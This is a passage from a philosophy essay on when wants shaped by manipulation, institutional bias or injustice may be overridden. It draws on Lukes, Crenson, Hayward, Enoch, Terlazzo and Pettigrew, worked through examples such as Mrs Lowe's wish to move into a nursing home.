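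Cohen also argues that manipulation is "not even typically bad", and seems so only because the most extreme examples are. He counts as manipulation many of the small things people do to put each other at ease, such as calming someone's insecurities without using argument. The encyclopedia replies that people who call an influence manipulative are usually criticising it. But some of Cohen's examples are hard to dismiss. In one, a beggar waits to approach a father until he is buying expensive chocolates in front of his children. The father gives him money, which fits the father's own values. If this was manipulation, as Cohen thinks, it didn't leave the father with a faulty want, and nobody would have any reason to take the money back on his behalf.

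### Whose standards decide

Anyone who thinks a want is faulty must judge it by some standard. In 1996 Noggle used the influencer's own standard. He compared manipulation to lying, since a liar says what he believes to be false, whether or not it is. He also wanted a rule that people could follow, and someone trying not to manipulate others can only go by his own view of what they ought to believe and feel. Noggle stated that he was defining what it is to act manipulatively, not what it is to be manipulated.

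But deciding whether to override a want requires knowing what has happened to B. Suppose that both nephews, instead of hiding letters, tell their aunts that the council's carers murder old people. Mrs Hall's nephew is lying, while Mrs Price's nephew believes it. Both women are terrified and decide to sell. Only the liar has acted manipulatively by the influencer's standards, so the judge could protect Mrs Hall but not Mrs Price, as on Ware's account.

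Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, gives another example, in which a racist school principal thinks a student from a group he despises ought to be fearful and talks down to her to make her so. He believes he is bringing her closer to how she should be, so Noggle's account implies that he isn't manipulating her. The account also seems to imply that he would be manipulating her if professional habit once led him to treat her with respect.

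One could use the target's standards instead. Noggle objects that the influencer may not know what they are, but this matters less to a judge, who can ask. Werner makes the better objection that manipulators often exploit weaknesses their targets already have, such as a tendency to feel irrationally guilty. Someone with that tendency may think her guilt entirely justified and so meet her own standards, as the woman who starves herself does.

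The remaining option is to use objective standards, as Jason Hanna does. Mrs Hall and Mrs Price then have the same fault, whatever their nephews believed. Noggle later proposed judging individuals by their own standards and using objective ones for questions of public policy, such as whether health workers should use nudges. Werner worries that this would leave the word with two unconnected uses. That seems a minor problem here, because blaming A and overriding B's want are separate decisions.

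Some faults are easy to establish objectively. For example, anyone can check that a belief that the council's carers murder people is false. It is harder to tell whether a want fits the person's own beliefs about her reasons, but at least she supplies the standard. Faults in someone's emotions, or in how much weight he gives to the things he cares about, are harder still to establish. Noggle doubted in 1996 that there was any objective standard for whether a situation calls for anger or only annoyance. It is no easier to say how guilty a man should feel about playing football, or how much a father of 97 should be willing to risk for a difficult son. Mr Meyers already knew that going home to KF was dangerous. To conclude that his reasoning was damaged, one has to think that he cared too much about KF and too little about his own safety, which is largely a judgement about what was good for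 him.

An official was supposed to be able to identify a manipulated want without first deciding whether it is bad for the person. If he can't, he is relying on his own view of the person's interests from the start. Barnhill's definition makes this reliance explicit, because nobody can apply it without knowing what typically serves people's interests.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sarah Skwire made a complaint of this kind about *Phishing for Phools* (2015), a book on manipulative marketing by George Akerlof and Robert Shiller. In her view, the two economists inferred that sellers had manipulated people because those people's choices looked irrational to them, and this showed contempt for the decisions of people poorer than themselves.

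An official could avoid the problem by considering only whether a person has false beliefs, or wants that clash with her own view of her reasons. He could then discount what Mrs Hall and Mrs Price wanted before they saw the letters. But he would have to leave Mr Meyers alone, and probably the woman who starves herself as well.

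## Wants shaped by biased institutions

No single person made the woman who starves herself want so little. Her mother taught her to eat last, but her mother had learned it the same way, and so had everyone else they knew. If something is wrong with what she wants, the problem most likely comes from the way of life she grew up in.

Suppose, in a milder case, that Mrs Lowe, who is 82, lives in a district where the council pays the full cost of a nursing home but only half the cost of help at home. The local hospital's discharge form has a box for nursing homes but none for help at home. Most of her friends have moved into nursing homes, and she has never met anyone her age who stayed at home with carers. She wants to move too. Nobody has deliberately hidden information from her, and she can recite the council's rates. Councillors set those rates thirty years ago, when there were few carers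 to hire, and nobody has reviewed them since. This is institutional bias, in which rules, practices and organisations favour some interests although nobody has decided that they should.

### Keeping issues off the agenda

Political scientists came to this subject through a dispute about who governs American cities. In a 1961 study of New Haven, Robert Dahl examined decisions about redevelopment, schools and party nominations, and counted whose proposals won. Different people prevailed on different issues, so he concluded that no single elite ran the city. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected in 1962 that this method covers only disputes that reach a decision. People also exercise power by confining politics to issues that don't threaten them. As Stone (2006) notes, the objection was neither elitist nor pluralist, since one can accept it without thinking that a small group runs everything.

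Bachrach and Baratz took up E. E. Schattschneider's phrase "the mobilization of bias". Their later book, quoted in Lukes's *Power* (2005), defines it as a set of dominant values, beliefs, rituals and procedures that consistently benefits some groups at the expense of others. The beneficiaries are usually a minority, but they can be a majority, as opponents of the Vietnam War discovered. A "nondecision" is a decision that suppresses or thwarts a challenge to the decision-maker's values or interests, sometimes before anyone has voiced it. People can make nondecisions unknowingly, because simply supporting the usual procedures tends to keep challenges out.

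However, Bachrach and Baratz thought a researcher had to find a grievance, though people might express it only in private. If he found no sign of conflict, he had to presume that people agreed with the existing arrangements. They admitted that he could not tell whether everyone's acquiescence was genuine, and suggested that perhaps only a philosopher could usefully analyse the problem. Their account therefore covers people whose wants go unheard, but not Mrs Lowe, who has no complaint.

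They also define manipulation as compliance by someone who does not recognise the source or the exact nature of the demand on him. This is close to Ware's condition about B's ignorance, and *The Concept of Manipulation* cites the pages where the definition appears. Mrs Lowe's case doesn't clearly meet this definition either, because nobody has demanded anything of her.

### Power over what people want

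In an essay first published in 1974, Lukes argued that Bachrach and Baratz had left out the most effective use of power, which is to prevent grievances from arising at all. People may accept their place because they can imagine no alternative, think it natural, or believe that God ordained it. Anyone who assumes that people without grievances must genuinely consent has ruled out manipulated consent by definition. Lukes called preventing grievances the third dimension of power, after winning open disputes and controlling the agenda. Nobody has to plan it, since group habits and institutional practices can sustain a bias that no individual chose. A 2005 edition added two chapters to the essay, and *Power* (Lukes 2021) added two more, which develop the theory and illustrate it with empirical cases.

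Lukes connects each dimension with a view of people's interests. Liberals, he says, identify interests with the wants people show by taking part in politics. Reformists add the wants people have little chance to express. Radicals think that wants may themselves come from a system that works against the people who have them, so they look to what people would want if they were able to choose. Ware's liberal differs somewhat from Lukes's, since Ware wrote in 1981 that liberals and radicals now widely agreed that wants and interests were different, even if they disagreed about interests in other ways.

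When A has power over B, Lukes defines B's real interests as what B would choose under conditions of relative autonomy, and in particular independently of A's power, for example by taking part in democratic decisions. He insists that B, not A, should identify those interests. Anyone who says that power has shaped B's want must therefore defend both the claim that B would have wanted something else if A had not acted, or failed to act, as A did, and an account of how A brought the change about.

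In Mrs Lowe's case, we would ask what she would want if the council paid equally for care at home and in a nursing home, and she had known people who grew old in each. If she would then stay in her house, the council's rates may have turned her against her real interests, but not if she would still choose a nursing home.

Herbert Marcuse had made a more sweeping claim in *One-Dimensional Man* (1964). He called needs false if particular social interests impose them on people and if those needs perpetuate toil, aggression, misery and injustice. He counted most of the usual needs to relax, have fun and buy what advertisements recommend as false. Marcuse accepted that people must ultimately decide for themselves which of their needs are true, but only once they are free to answer. This condition is close to Lukes's test. Lukes doesn't share Marcuse's picture of nearly total control, though, because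 he thinks the third dimension of power affects only particular parts of life, and never completely.

### Dirty air in Gary

Lukes's main example comes from Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), which examines why some American cities took so long to make an issue of their dirty air. Gary and East Chicago, neighbouring cities in Indiana, were equally polluted at the time and had similar populations. East Chicago adopted controls in 1949, but Gary did not do so until 1962. Crenson argued that this was because a single company, U.S. Steel, had built Gary and dominated it, whereas East Chicago had several steel companies. Gary also had a strong party organisation, which East Chicago lacked when it passed its ordinance.

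U.S. Steel seldom did anything about the issue of air pollution. For years its reputation for power was enough to deter people from raising it. One campaigner recalled that the company's executives would nod, agree that air pollution was terrible, and then neither support nor oppose action. He thought an open fight might have achieved something. When the issue did emerge, largely because the state or federal government was threatening to act, the company influenced the ordinance's contents without taking any action on it.

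Crenson then analysed interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. Air pollution was less likely to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power, and where industry kept quiet about pollution. This is partly because everyone shares the benefits of clean air, while the costs fall on a few firms that have good reason to resist. Strong parties usually hindered the issue too, since clean air gives them few favours to hand out. But where people thought industry powerful, a strong party made the issue more likely to survive. Gary had both a strong party and an industry with a reputation for power, so it is unclear whether its party organisation contributed to the delay.

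All this is good evidence that a dominant company can keep pollution off a city's agenda, but the dates are weaker evidence than they seem. According to the Encyclopedia of Chicago, public concern about air quality in the Chicago area grew after a disaster in London in 1962. The gap between the two cities may therefore be due more to East Chicago acting early than to Gary acting late.

The study reveals much less about what the residents wanted. Lukes argues that people would rather not be poisoned, at least if they can have clean air without losing their jobs. He is surely right, but then most people in Gary probably wanted clean air all along, and some were campaigning for it. U.S. Steel seems to have suppressed a demand, but people can go on wanting something for years even if they think it's hopeless to demand it. Crenson did suggest that local institutions and leaders influence what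 people choose to care about, and that a restricted agenda can stunt the public's political awareness, but interviews with political leaders are weak evidence for that. Lukes places the study on the border between the second and third dimensions of power.

The proviso about jobs also matters, because a steelworker who preferred smoke to unemployment may have understood his position perfectly. In 2005 Lukes wrote that such a worker's real interest was in having both clean air and a job, which would require pollution controls throughout the United States so that no town was at a disadvantage. That seems right, but nobody in Gary could choose that outcome. An official who overrode the worker's want by imposing controls on Gary alone might have put him out of work without giving him what he would have chosen under better conditions.

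### Whether power needs a responsible agent

In Gary, there was a company to blame. Lukes thinks that power always requires an agent who could have acted differently. Without one, the explanation is structural and "power" is the wrong word. This requirement is looser than Ware's, which calls for a responsible manipulator. Lukes's agent can be a group or an institution, can exercise power by doing nothing, and need not know the effects if it could have found them out. A drug company that sells a dangerous drug without testing it exercises power over the public. In Lukes's view, cigarette companies did not exercise this power before anyone supposed that smoking might be harmful.

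Even for Lukes, a want that came from a biased social order involving no agent is not a product of power. Mrs Lowe's want may be a product of power, because the council could have reviewed its rates.

The political theorist Clarissa Hayward thinks this leaves out too much. *Nobody to Shoot?*, her dialogue with Lukes from about 2008, takes its title from John Steinbeck's *The Grapes of Wrath*. In the novel, a tenant farmer wants to shoot whoever is responsible for bulldozing his house. The tractor driver says he gets his orders from the bank, and the bank gets its orders from the East, so there may be nobody to shoot.

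Hayward's best example is the mortgage programme of the US Federal Housing Administration. From its start to the early 1960s, the programme insured the mortgages on nearly a third of new housing in the country, but less than 2% of those mortgages went to African Americans. White families could get cheap loans on condition that they bought homes in racially exclusive areas. At that stage one could have named the officials responsible. But the programme also gave the buyers something new to protect, the value of houses in white neighbourhoods. By 2008 no federal agency discriminated in this way, but homeowners looking after their investments still produced racial and class inequalities, without many of them needing to be bad people. Hayward argues that critical studies of power should include these constraints because people made them and could remove them. Following the philosopher Iris Young,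 she adds that people can share a political responsibility to change an arrangement without being morally at fault for it.

Lukes replies that talk of structures gives powerful people an excuse. When Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, treated his role as fixed by the Constitution, saying that it made state and local officials the first responders. Warren Evans, a sheriff in Michigan, chose to send food, water and rescuers despite his governor's plea to wait for a formal request. Lukes thinks that reserving the word "power" for agents keeps us asking which official was right, and that we can oppose a structural constraint without calling it "power".

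Lukes's view is the better one for deciding whom to hold to account, but it helps less in deciding whose wants are defective. Imagine two smokers who got the same craving from the same sort of advertisement. One started before anybody suspected smoking was harmful, and the other when the companies could have found out. By Lukes's reasoning, the companies exercised power over only the second. That is a reason to sue them on the second smoker's behalf, but the two cravings are alike, just as Mrs Hall's want was like Mrs Price's.

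Hayward's example also shows, however, that a want can be the product of institutional bias without giving anyone even a weak reason to override it in the person's own interests. The mortgage programme most plainly shaped the wants of the white homeowners, who profited from it. Suppose one of them votes to keep flats out of his suburb. A biased institution helped to produce that want, but nobody would propose to override it for his own good. The government might overrule him for the sake of the people he is keeping out, but that isn't paternalism.

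### Bias and ordinary influence

Every society shapes what its members want, and most of this is harmless. Lukes quotes the philosopher Charles Taylor, who notes that we come to like the food we ate as children. If we called that domination by our culture, the word would no longer be useful. Lukes agrees, and reserves "domination" for influence that frustrates a person's desires, purposes or interests, or prevents him from forming them. Mrs Lowe's taste for strong tea and her wish for a nursing home both come from where she has lived. Only the influence behind her wish for a nursing home could count as domination, and only if moving would be bad for her in some way.

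This is a sensible use of the word "domination", but as a test for manipulated wants it has the same drawback as Barnhill's definition. An official must decide what is good for Mrs Lowe before applying the test.

If we dropped the reference to harm and counted every want that biased rules helped to produce, almost any want would count as manipulated, because it is hard to think of rules that favour nobody. Even if the council paid equally for nursing homes and for carers, its rates would still favour both over moving in with a daughter. Counting only wants that unjust institutions produce would be narrower, but it would require a theory of justice.

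### Evidence of a shaped want

The political scientists Nelson Polsby and Raymond Wolfinger doubted that anyone could study this sort of power. Polsby argued that infinitely many things fail to happen in any town, and that an outsider who picks out the important ones is likely to bias the results. Wolfinger added that when people don't act as a theory of their interests predicts, either power has prevented them or the theory is wrong, and we can't tell which. Lukes answers that the difficulty of showing that someone exercised power does not prove that nobody did.

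Showing that somebody benefits from a person's want doesn't show that they caused it. The owners of nursing homes profit from what Mrs Lowe wants, but they would also profit if she had come to want it on her own. The social theorist Jon Elster argues against Lukes that rulers may likewise gain from their subjects' resignation without having caused it. Lukes agrees that evidence of a cause is needed, but he thinks Elster is too quick to doubt that rulers can produce such resignation.

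Besides comparisons like Crenson's, Lukes suggests looking at what people do when control over them loosens, as it did in Czechoslovakia in 1968, or when they get a chance to escape. Such behavior suggests that not everyone in India accepted the caste system, though it can look that way. Lower castes that grew richer often adopted Brahmin customs in order to rise, although this was forbidden in theory, and many Untouchables converted to Islam, Christianity or Buddhism, which offered hope of escaping discrimination. The conversions are stronger evidence that people rejected the system, because trying to rise within a hierarchy may be a way of accepting it, as Lukes concedes.

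They are better evidence that people rejected their position than that power had ever shaped their wants. Someone who leaves at the first opportunity may have wanted to leave for years. James Scott, who studied slaves, serfs and other subordinate groups, argues that they mostly pretend to consent and speak differently among themselves. Lukes thinks Scott has described only one of many responses to domination, and that real and feigned consent can coexist in the same person. But where Scott is right, people have concealed their wants, so there is no manipulated want to override. If people instead keep the same want after the pressure has gone, a critic can say that they meant it all along and Lukes can say that the influence went deep, and behaviour alone won't settle which of them is right.

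Two of Lukes's other examples come closer to showing a change in what people perceive or value. In a survey taken in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began, 48.5% of widowers but only 2.5% of widows described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, although women were in considerably worse health and worse nourished. The economist Amartya Sen interprets the widows' answers as quiet acceptance of deprivation. His interpretation is persuasive because doctors can check people's health without asking how they feel. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes women's groups in Andhra Pradesh whose members quickly stopped approving of traditions of deference that had once seemed good to them. Their values appear to have changed, though some may already have had doubts they had never voiced.

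Mrs Lowe's want is harder to test. Suppose a neighbouring district pays equally for both kinds of care, and half as many people there move into nursing homes. That would be good evidence that the rates affect what people want, but a judge could not tell from it whether Mrs Lowe herself would have stayed at home under equal rates or moved anyway.

### Who could judge

Lukes says that B decides what her real interests are, but she would have to decide under conditions that don't yet exist. Ted Benton, an early critic, objected that an outside observer must therefore decide for her. The observer has to choose which conditions count as autonomous, judge how much of A's power must be removed, and make sure that nobody else's influence has replaced it. The women in Andhra Pradesh, for example, had joined a group, which may have put its own pressure on them. Benton also doubted whether someone with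 a radically different upbringing would still be the same person. If Mrs Lowe would have been a different person after a life in another district among other friends, it is hard to see why that person's choice should settle what happens to Mrs Lowe.

Lukes later argued that there is no final list of real interests. Which interests count as real depends on what one is trying to explain. They may be material interests in one study and basic human capabilities in another. A social scientist can work like this because he can state his assumptions and leave others to try different ones, but a judge has to either let Mrs Lowe move or stop her.

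Institutions also shape the views of whoever is judging a person's wants. A council officer who doubts that Mrs Lowe really wants a nursing home may have spent her career filling in a form with only one box. Or the council may have recently started closing nursing homes to save money, so everyone in her office now talks about independence. Bachrach and Baratz noticed that people who defend the existing order may be unaware of any alternative to it. Reformers may also be unaware of what shaped their opinions. Even an official from another district, who hasn't picked up this council's habits, would have picked up those of her own.

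The political scientist Colin Hay complains that Lukes treats ordinary people as dupes whose true interests an academic can discern from an ivory tower. Lukes replies that it isn't condescending to recognise that power can mislead people. He points out that Mill described how Victorian women's upbringing taught them to submit, and also observed that more and more women could see this for themselves. That is a fair defence of the theory as an explanation of why people comply, but using it to justify overriding their wants is riskier, as Lukes recognised in 1974. He considered a case in which A's preferences for B match B's real interests better than B's own preferences do. One answer was that A might exercise power over B for a short time, until B recognised those interests. Lukes admitted that this could seem to offer "a paternalist licence for tyranny". He was attracted to the opposite answer,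 that B has a real interest in autonomy, which most attempts to control him against his will would violate. He still inclined towards the first answer, and relied on the requirement of evidence, and on B's own choice, to limit the danger.

But B's recognition comes too late to guide the person who overrides him, and even then it may be weak evidence of what he really wanted. Suppose a judge stops Mrs Lowe from moving, and after a year with carers she says that he was right. She may have discovered what she really wanted, or she may have adapted her wants to the only option he left her.

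A better way for the council to find out would be to pay equally for both kinds of care, introduce her to some people who have stayed at home, and ask her again. Her lifelong habits might remain, but she could choose under fairer conditions without anyone first having to override her want or guess what she would choose.

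## Wants shaped by injustice

Mrs Lowe's wish for a nursing home seems suspect in a way that her taste for strong tea does not. One explanation is that the council may have wronged her by favouring nursing homes over carers, whereas nobody wronged her by serving strong tea. Enoch proposed in 2020 that a want has an autonomy deficit if unjust conditions shaped it "in the appropriate way", where the conditions must violate the rights or entitlements of the person who has the want.

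If the vine is simply too high for the fox, nobody has wronged him. His indifference to the grapes may be irrational, but it doesn't have this deficit. Suppose instead that the fox is entitled to the grapes and could easily reach them, but Aesop takes them away because he needs the story. If the fox then comes to prefer going without grapes, Enoch says, his new preference is not autonomous. Ware might also call this manipulation, since Aesop wants the fox to change his mind. But Enoch's criterion gives the same result if Aesop only wanted to make wine and never thought about the fox.

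The criterion normally requires that the injustice be towards the person whose want it shaped, so it would not normally cover the white homeowners who wanted to keep flats out of their suburbs. The mortgage programme behind that want wronged the African Americans it shut out, not the homeowners.

### Wants that are bad in themselves

A simpler objection to someone's wanting to go hungry is that hunger is bad for her, whatever led her to want it. Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, attributes a theory of this sort to Martha Nussbaum, who argues that governments should secure certain basic capabilities for everyone. Nussbaum's examples include women in Andhra Pradesh who had no electricity, teachers or buses and did not think this was bad. She doesn't object to every adaptation, since a child who stops wanting to fly like a bird avoids a lifetime of frustration.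 On Terlazzo's reconstruction of her early view, a preference is adaptive if the person who holds it fails to recognise the value of something on Nussbaum's list of capabilities.

Terlazzo thinks Nussbaum's theory respects people's freedom to live by their own convictions but denies them another kind of respect, because the state would refuse to recognise some of those convictions as valuable. Nussbaum would offer people opportunities without forcing them to take any. If her list of opportunities includes friendship, a hermit could still live alone, but the state would officially regard his love of solitude as a defect.

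Enoch has other reasons for rejecting tests based on what a person wants. Unjust means can produce a good want. If a school cures a boy of idleness by locking him up until he loves work, his love of work is not fully his own, even though there is nothing wrong with loving work. Enoch also thinks that any want could be autonomous in some setting, as with the wife who goes hungry out of pure love. He sees no contrary intuition, because the examples that make a want look suspect always include an oppressive background.

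Wanting to go hungry is so extreme that one may doubt whether such a want is ever autonomous. Pettigrew takes a milder example from Virginia Woolf's "Professions for Women", which describes a phantom called the Angel in the House, who takes the leg when there is chicken, sits in the draught, and never has a wish of her own. Pettigrew suspects that if a man with a balanced upbringing in a fairly equal society had reached the same preferences by reflection, people would find them strange but almost admirable. That seems right. An official can still use the content of a want to decide whether to investigate it, since nobody investigates why people want enough to eat, but the content can't settle whether the want is the person's own.

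A test based on history does not have to call the Angel's values mistaken, but it may still offend her. *Respecting the Oppressed in the Personal Autonomy Debate* (Daventry 2020) describes a common complaint that demanding theories of autonomy disrespect oppressed people by implying that they lack it. Enoch answers that the fault lies in the person's situation, not in her, and that she can have a want that isn't fully autonomous and still be a full agent, responsible for what she does. This is a fair answer about blame, but it would probably not console a woman who has just heard that her deepest commitment isn't really hers.

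### Histories without moral terms

Christman tests a want by its history while trying to avoid moral judgements. Enoch rejects this test because oppression can shape the attitudes it relies on. The alternative is a list of things that undermine autonomy, with coercion and manipulation at the top.

Enoch doubts that such a list would cover everyone it should, because deeply oppressed people have not necessarily been coerced or manipulated. He also doubts that the items on it can be defined without moral terms. A lifeguard who refuses to rescue a swimmer unless the swimmer pays is making a threat, but a passing boatman who offers a tired swimmer a lift for the same money may simply be selling a service. To tell the two cases apart, we have to know what the lifeguard already owed the swimmer. Enoch thinks manipulation is even harder to define neutrally. Finally, a bare list does not explain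 why its items belong together, and he hopes injustice can explain what they have in common.

If he is right about manipulation, an official cannot establish that somebody manipulated Mrs Hall before considering questions of right and wrong. To find that she was manipulated, the official must judge, among other things, that her nephew was wrong to hide her post.

Enoch's criterion doesn't fit neatly into Ware's argument, though. The second step of that argument requires a condition C that every manipulated want must meet, but Enoch's condition is sufficient for a deficit, not necessary. Enoch describes a man whom poverty has taught to settle for very little. If his poverty was an injustice, his modest wants have a deficit. If it wasn't, they may still have one, because he may wish that he wanted more. If he has no such wish and nobody wronged him, there may be no deficit. False beliefs can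 also produce deficits. So a want that no injustice shaped may still not be the person's own, and a liberal who relied on the necessity premise could not conclude from the absence of injustice that he must leave the want alone.

### The pianist in the locked room

"The appropriate way" includes several unstated qualifications. One is that a preference shaped by injustice can fail to be autonomous even when some greater good justifies the injustice. Suppose a government wrongs a farmer by flooding his valley for a reservoir that a city desperately needs, and he comes to prefer town life. The need for water may excuse the government, but it doesn't make his new preference autonomous.

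The shaping must also be sensitive to the injustice of the circumstances. Enoch imagines that someone kidnaps him and keeps him for years in a room with a piano and little else. He comes to love playing, and still loves it after his release. The kidnapping was an injustice towards him and helped to cause the want, but he doesn't think this makes the want any less his own, because the injustice seems tangential to how he came to play. He admits that this leaves the condition unclear, and relies partly on our ability to recognise deviant causal chains.

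The condition is hard to state in a way that excludes the pianist but includes Aesop's fox. One test is whether the want would have formed if the same circumstances had come about without any injustice. The kidnapping would then be tangential, since an avalanche that trapped the pianist in a cabin with a piano might have had the same effect. But Aesop's theft would be tangential too, since the fox would have gone off grapes just as quickly if hail had destroyed them. Another test is whether the want changed because of the very thing the person had a right against. This includes the fox, because Aesop wronged him by taking the grapes, and losing them changed what he wanted. But it also includes the pianist, because the kidnapper wronged him by cutting him off from everything else he might have done, which is why he spent his days at the piano.

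The hail also raises a broader doubt, because a fox who loses his grapes to hail and a fox whose grapes Aesop steals may have the same beliefs and console themselves in the same way. It is odd that only the second should have a want that is less than his own. Enoch's defence is that an autonomous person is the author of her life story, while somebody who acts on a want that injustice gave her is more like "a pawn in someone else's game". The first fox isn't a pawn, because nobody took his grapes. Enoch concedes that he has no analysis of this kind of authorship, but is willing to gamble that a good one would support him. In a note he adds that he isn't sure whether living by an ordinary adaptive preference, like the first fox's, has the value of non-alienation. If it doesn't, the adaptation may be what is wrong with both foxes' wants, and the theft may affect only what Aesop owes.

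The criterion handles the two nephews better than Ware's does. Both kept letters they had no right to keep. If someone can violate a person's rights without being to blame, both Mrs Hall and Mrs Price suffered an injustice, and the judge can treat their wants alike. A woman who lost the same letters in a flood suffered no injustice. Enoch could still say that her ignorance makes her want deficient in another way, but then ignorance would explain all three cases without any appeal to injustice.

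A want is less autonomous the more serious the injustice that shaped it, and the larger the part that injustice played compared with the want's other causes. If the fox had just discovered figs and would have lost interest in grapes anyway, so that either cause was enough by itself, Enoch thinks the fox's preference may still be autonomous.

Even a want with a serious deficit can become the person's own if she later endorses it while well informed. Enoch agrees that requiring such reflection for every autonomous want would be too demanding, but thinks the requirement is reasonable when there is an injustice to make up for. Suppose Mrs Lowe finds out how the council set its rates, thinks them unfair, spends a few afternoons with people who have carers at home, and still wants a nursing home. It would be hard to deny that the want is now hers. Her saying only that she has always been happy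 with it would be much weaker evidence.

### Worthwhile options

Enoch says that he follows Terlazzo in combining a want's history with a moral standard. Her own later account applies the standard to the options a person had when the want formed. Someone can autonomously prefer a thing with no value, as long as she kept that preference on reflection while she had worthwhile alternatives. Terlazzo thus avoids the disrespect she found in Nussbaum's theory, because she judges the options a person had rather than the choice the person made.

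The two accounts often agree, since oppression usually leaves people with poor options, but they can disagree. Suppose Aesop steals the grapes from a fox whose den is surrounded by ripe figs, pears and plums. The fox had plenty of other good options when he went off grapes, so on Terlazzo's account nothing seems wrong with his preference, but on Enoch's there is a deficit because of the theft. In Enoch's other example, a teenager gave up music for philosophy. He says that if somebody lied to her about her talent, her agreement to let a friend take her instruments may not have the full force of consent, even if the friend had nothing to do with the lie. That is plausible even though philosophy is a good option, but the lie also left her with a false belief, which could explain the deficit by itself.

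Suppose a boy grows up on a remote island where thin soil and bad storms leave gathering seaweed as the only work, and he comes to want nothing else. Nobody has wronged him, so on Enoch's criterion injustice has not made his want defective. The want fails Terlazzo's criterion, just as it would if a landlord had banned every other trade. Her verdict seems better here, because the boy missed the same things in either case. Enoch could bring his verdict closer to hers by pointing out that a state may owe its citizens a decent range of options. If the government could have run a ferry to the mainland but didn't, the boy has a complaint against it.

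An official would probably find Terlazzo's account easier to use than Enoch's, because he can offer the boy a term at a mainland school and ask him again without deciding who wronged whom thirty years ago. He does have to decide which options are worthwhile, and the boy's family may think the mainland has nothing to offer. Enoch's criterion requires the official to have a view about justice. Enoch replies that we rarely need a complete theory, because paradigm cases of injustice are usually enough. That is true for women whose society routinely violates their rights, but less so for Mrs Lowe, because reasonable people could disagree about whether a council wrongs its residents by subsidising one kind of care more than another.

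### What the oppressed may come to value

Pettigrew argues that a want can be autonomous even when oppression has shaped it. He imagines a gay man in a severely homophobic society who values his self-sufficiency and prefers to solve his problems alone. The man faces attacks in the street, intimidation by the police and insecure work, and he realises that he cannot end these alone, so he grudgingly joins an activist group. At first he chafes at its commitment to collective action and keeps reminding himself that he has no other way to a better life. Over time he comes to value working with the others, and it becomes one of the things that give his life meaning. If he could defeat homophobia either alone or with his allies, he would now choose to do it with them.

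This is an adaptive preference, because he formed it when oppression against him meant that acting alone was not a real option. Enoch's criterion therefore seems to imply that the preference has an autonomy deficit. Pettigrew hesitates to say that, and most people probably would too.

Enoch might reply that the oppression was tangential, as the kidnapping was for the pianist. The activist would have needed his neighbours just as much if the sea had flooded his street every winter, and might have come to enjoy their company in the same way. But if the activist's preference counts as his own because bad weather could have produced it, so does the fox's. Enoch could instead appeal to later endorsement, since the activist understands the injustice he has suffered as well as anyone and could easily endorse his new values in full knowledge of it. That may be true, but his preference seems to be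 his own even if he has never asked where it came from.

A better reply is that deficits come in degrees. Oppression led the activist to his first meeting, but what he found there changed his mind. His new preference came mostly from his years with the group, so the deficit is small. However, this reply depends on how the preference formed as much as on how unjust its causes were, so someone who makes it has begun to change the criterion.

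Pettigrew's second example is an imaginary society where people believe that men have an innate wisdom, so nobody ever criticises or restricts a boy. Girls get something like a good modern upbringing, with plenty of freedom but also criticism and punishment when they are selfish, cruel or violent. The men turn out badly, while the women turn out well and come to value the restrictions they grew up with. The society is unjust to women because it regards them as less capable of running their own lives and as lacking moral sense. Yet Pettigrew is reluctant to say that the women's decent values are any less their own.

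This example is less convincing. A father may stop his daughter from hitting her brother because he thinks girls lack moral sense. That belief insults her, but stopping her was no injustice, since she had no right to hit him. Ordinary good parenting, done for a bad reason, shaped her values, so Enoch can say that no injustice towards her produced them. The boys are a more awkward case for him. Pettigrew suggests that the society may also fail in its duty to give them a moral education. If it does, an injustice towards the boys has shaped their selfishness, and Enoch's criterion implies that their wants as men are not fully their own, even though they look like the freest people in the society.

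### A circle of justice and wants

The other objection is that Enoch's account may be circular. Pettigrew points out that one sign of an unjust society is that its members don't get what they want, or get it only because their wants are defective. But Enoch determines whether those wants are defective partly by asking whether the society is unjust.

In an imagined society, the roles open to women involve caring for others, and the roles open to men reward looking after oneself. The women grow up somewhat altruistic and the men somewhat self-centred. Neither group goes to extremes, so nothing they want is irrational or bad in itself, and everyone gets a role that suits them perfectly. If the society is just, the women's wants are in order, and the fact that it satisfies them helps to show that it is just. If it is unjust, their wants are defective, and satisfying them is no evidence that it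 is just. Each answer supports itself, and nothing seems to decide between them. Pettigrew worries that there may be no fact about which is correct, not just that we would have trouble finding out.

Enoch anticipated something like this circularity. He says the injustice cannot be the same attack on autonomy that it is meant to explain, but it could be an earlier one. We would then need a wrong that we can identify without knowing whether the women's present wants are defective. Pettigrew's society may well contain such a wrong. A rule that bars women from engineering wrongs them whether or not any of them wants to be an engineer. A girl whose teacher punishes her for playing with tools has a complaint before she has any settled ambitions. Theories that define justice by rights or fair opportunities can therefore usually avoid the circularity, but it is a serious problem for anyone who thinks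 a society is just to the extent that it gives people what they want.

The example could be changed so that there are no rules or punishments, every job is open to everyone, and parents and storybooks just encourage girls to be a little kinder than boys. It is then hard to identify a wrong without first deciding whether the encouragement has distorted what the girls want, so the reasoning is circular again. Perhaps the case has no definite answer. That would matter less if such cases arose only in imaginary societies, but Mrs Lowe's council could defend its rates by saying that most residents prefer nursing homes. Whether this is a good defence depends on whether unfair rates gave them that preference.

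### How Holt came to want children

Pettigrew (2026), in *Consent and the Formation of Preferences*, examines the mechanisms by which people form preferences under unjust pressure, and argues that some of these can support effective consent while others cannot. Consent is effective if it makes something permissible that would otherwise be wrong. A short essay of September 2026, the Blog of the APA's *Consent and the Formation of Preferences*, explains the idea with examples. (The APA is the American Philosophical Association.)

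In one, you offer a guest an ornament he has admired, because you always want other people to have what they would like. You became so generous because your family punished you whenever you wanted something for yourself. In another, a patient consents to an experimental operation that might cure her completely or kill her. Her illness will stop her from working, and novels, films, school lessons and her parents have all taught her that only productive lives have value. Pettigrew thinks that the guest does something wrong by taking the ornament, though not as wrong as if he had threatened you, and that the surgeon does not act well by operating. (*First among equals?* (2024) raises a similar question for medical ethics, about preferences that are based on social injustice and may perpetuate it.)

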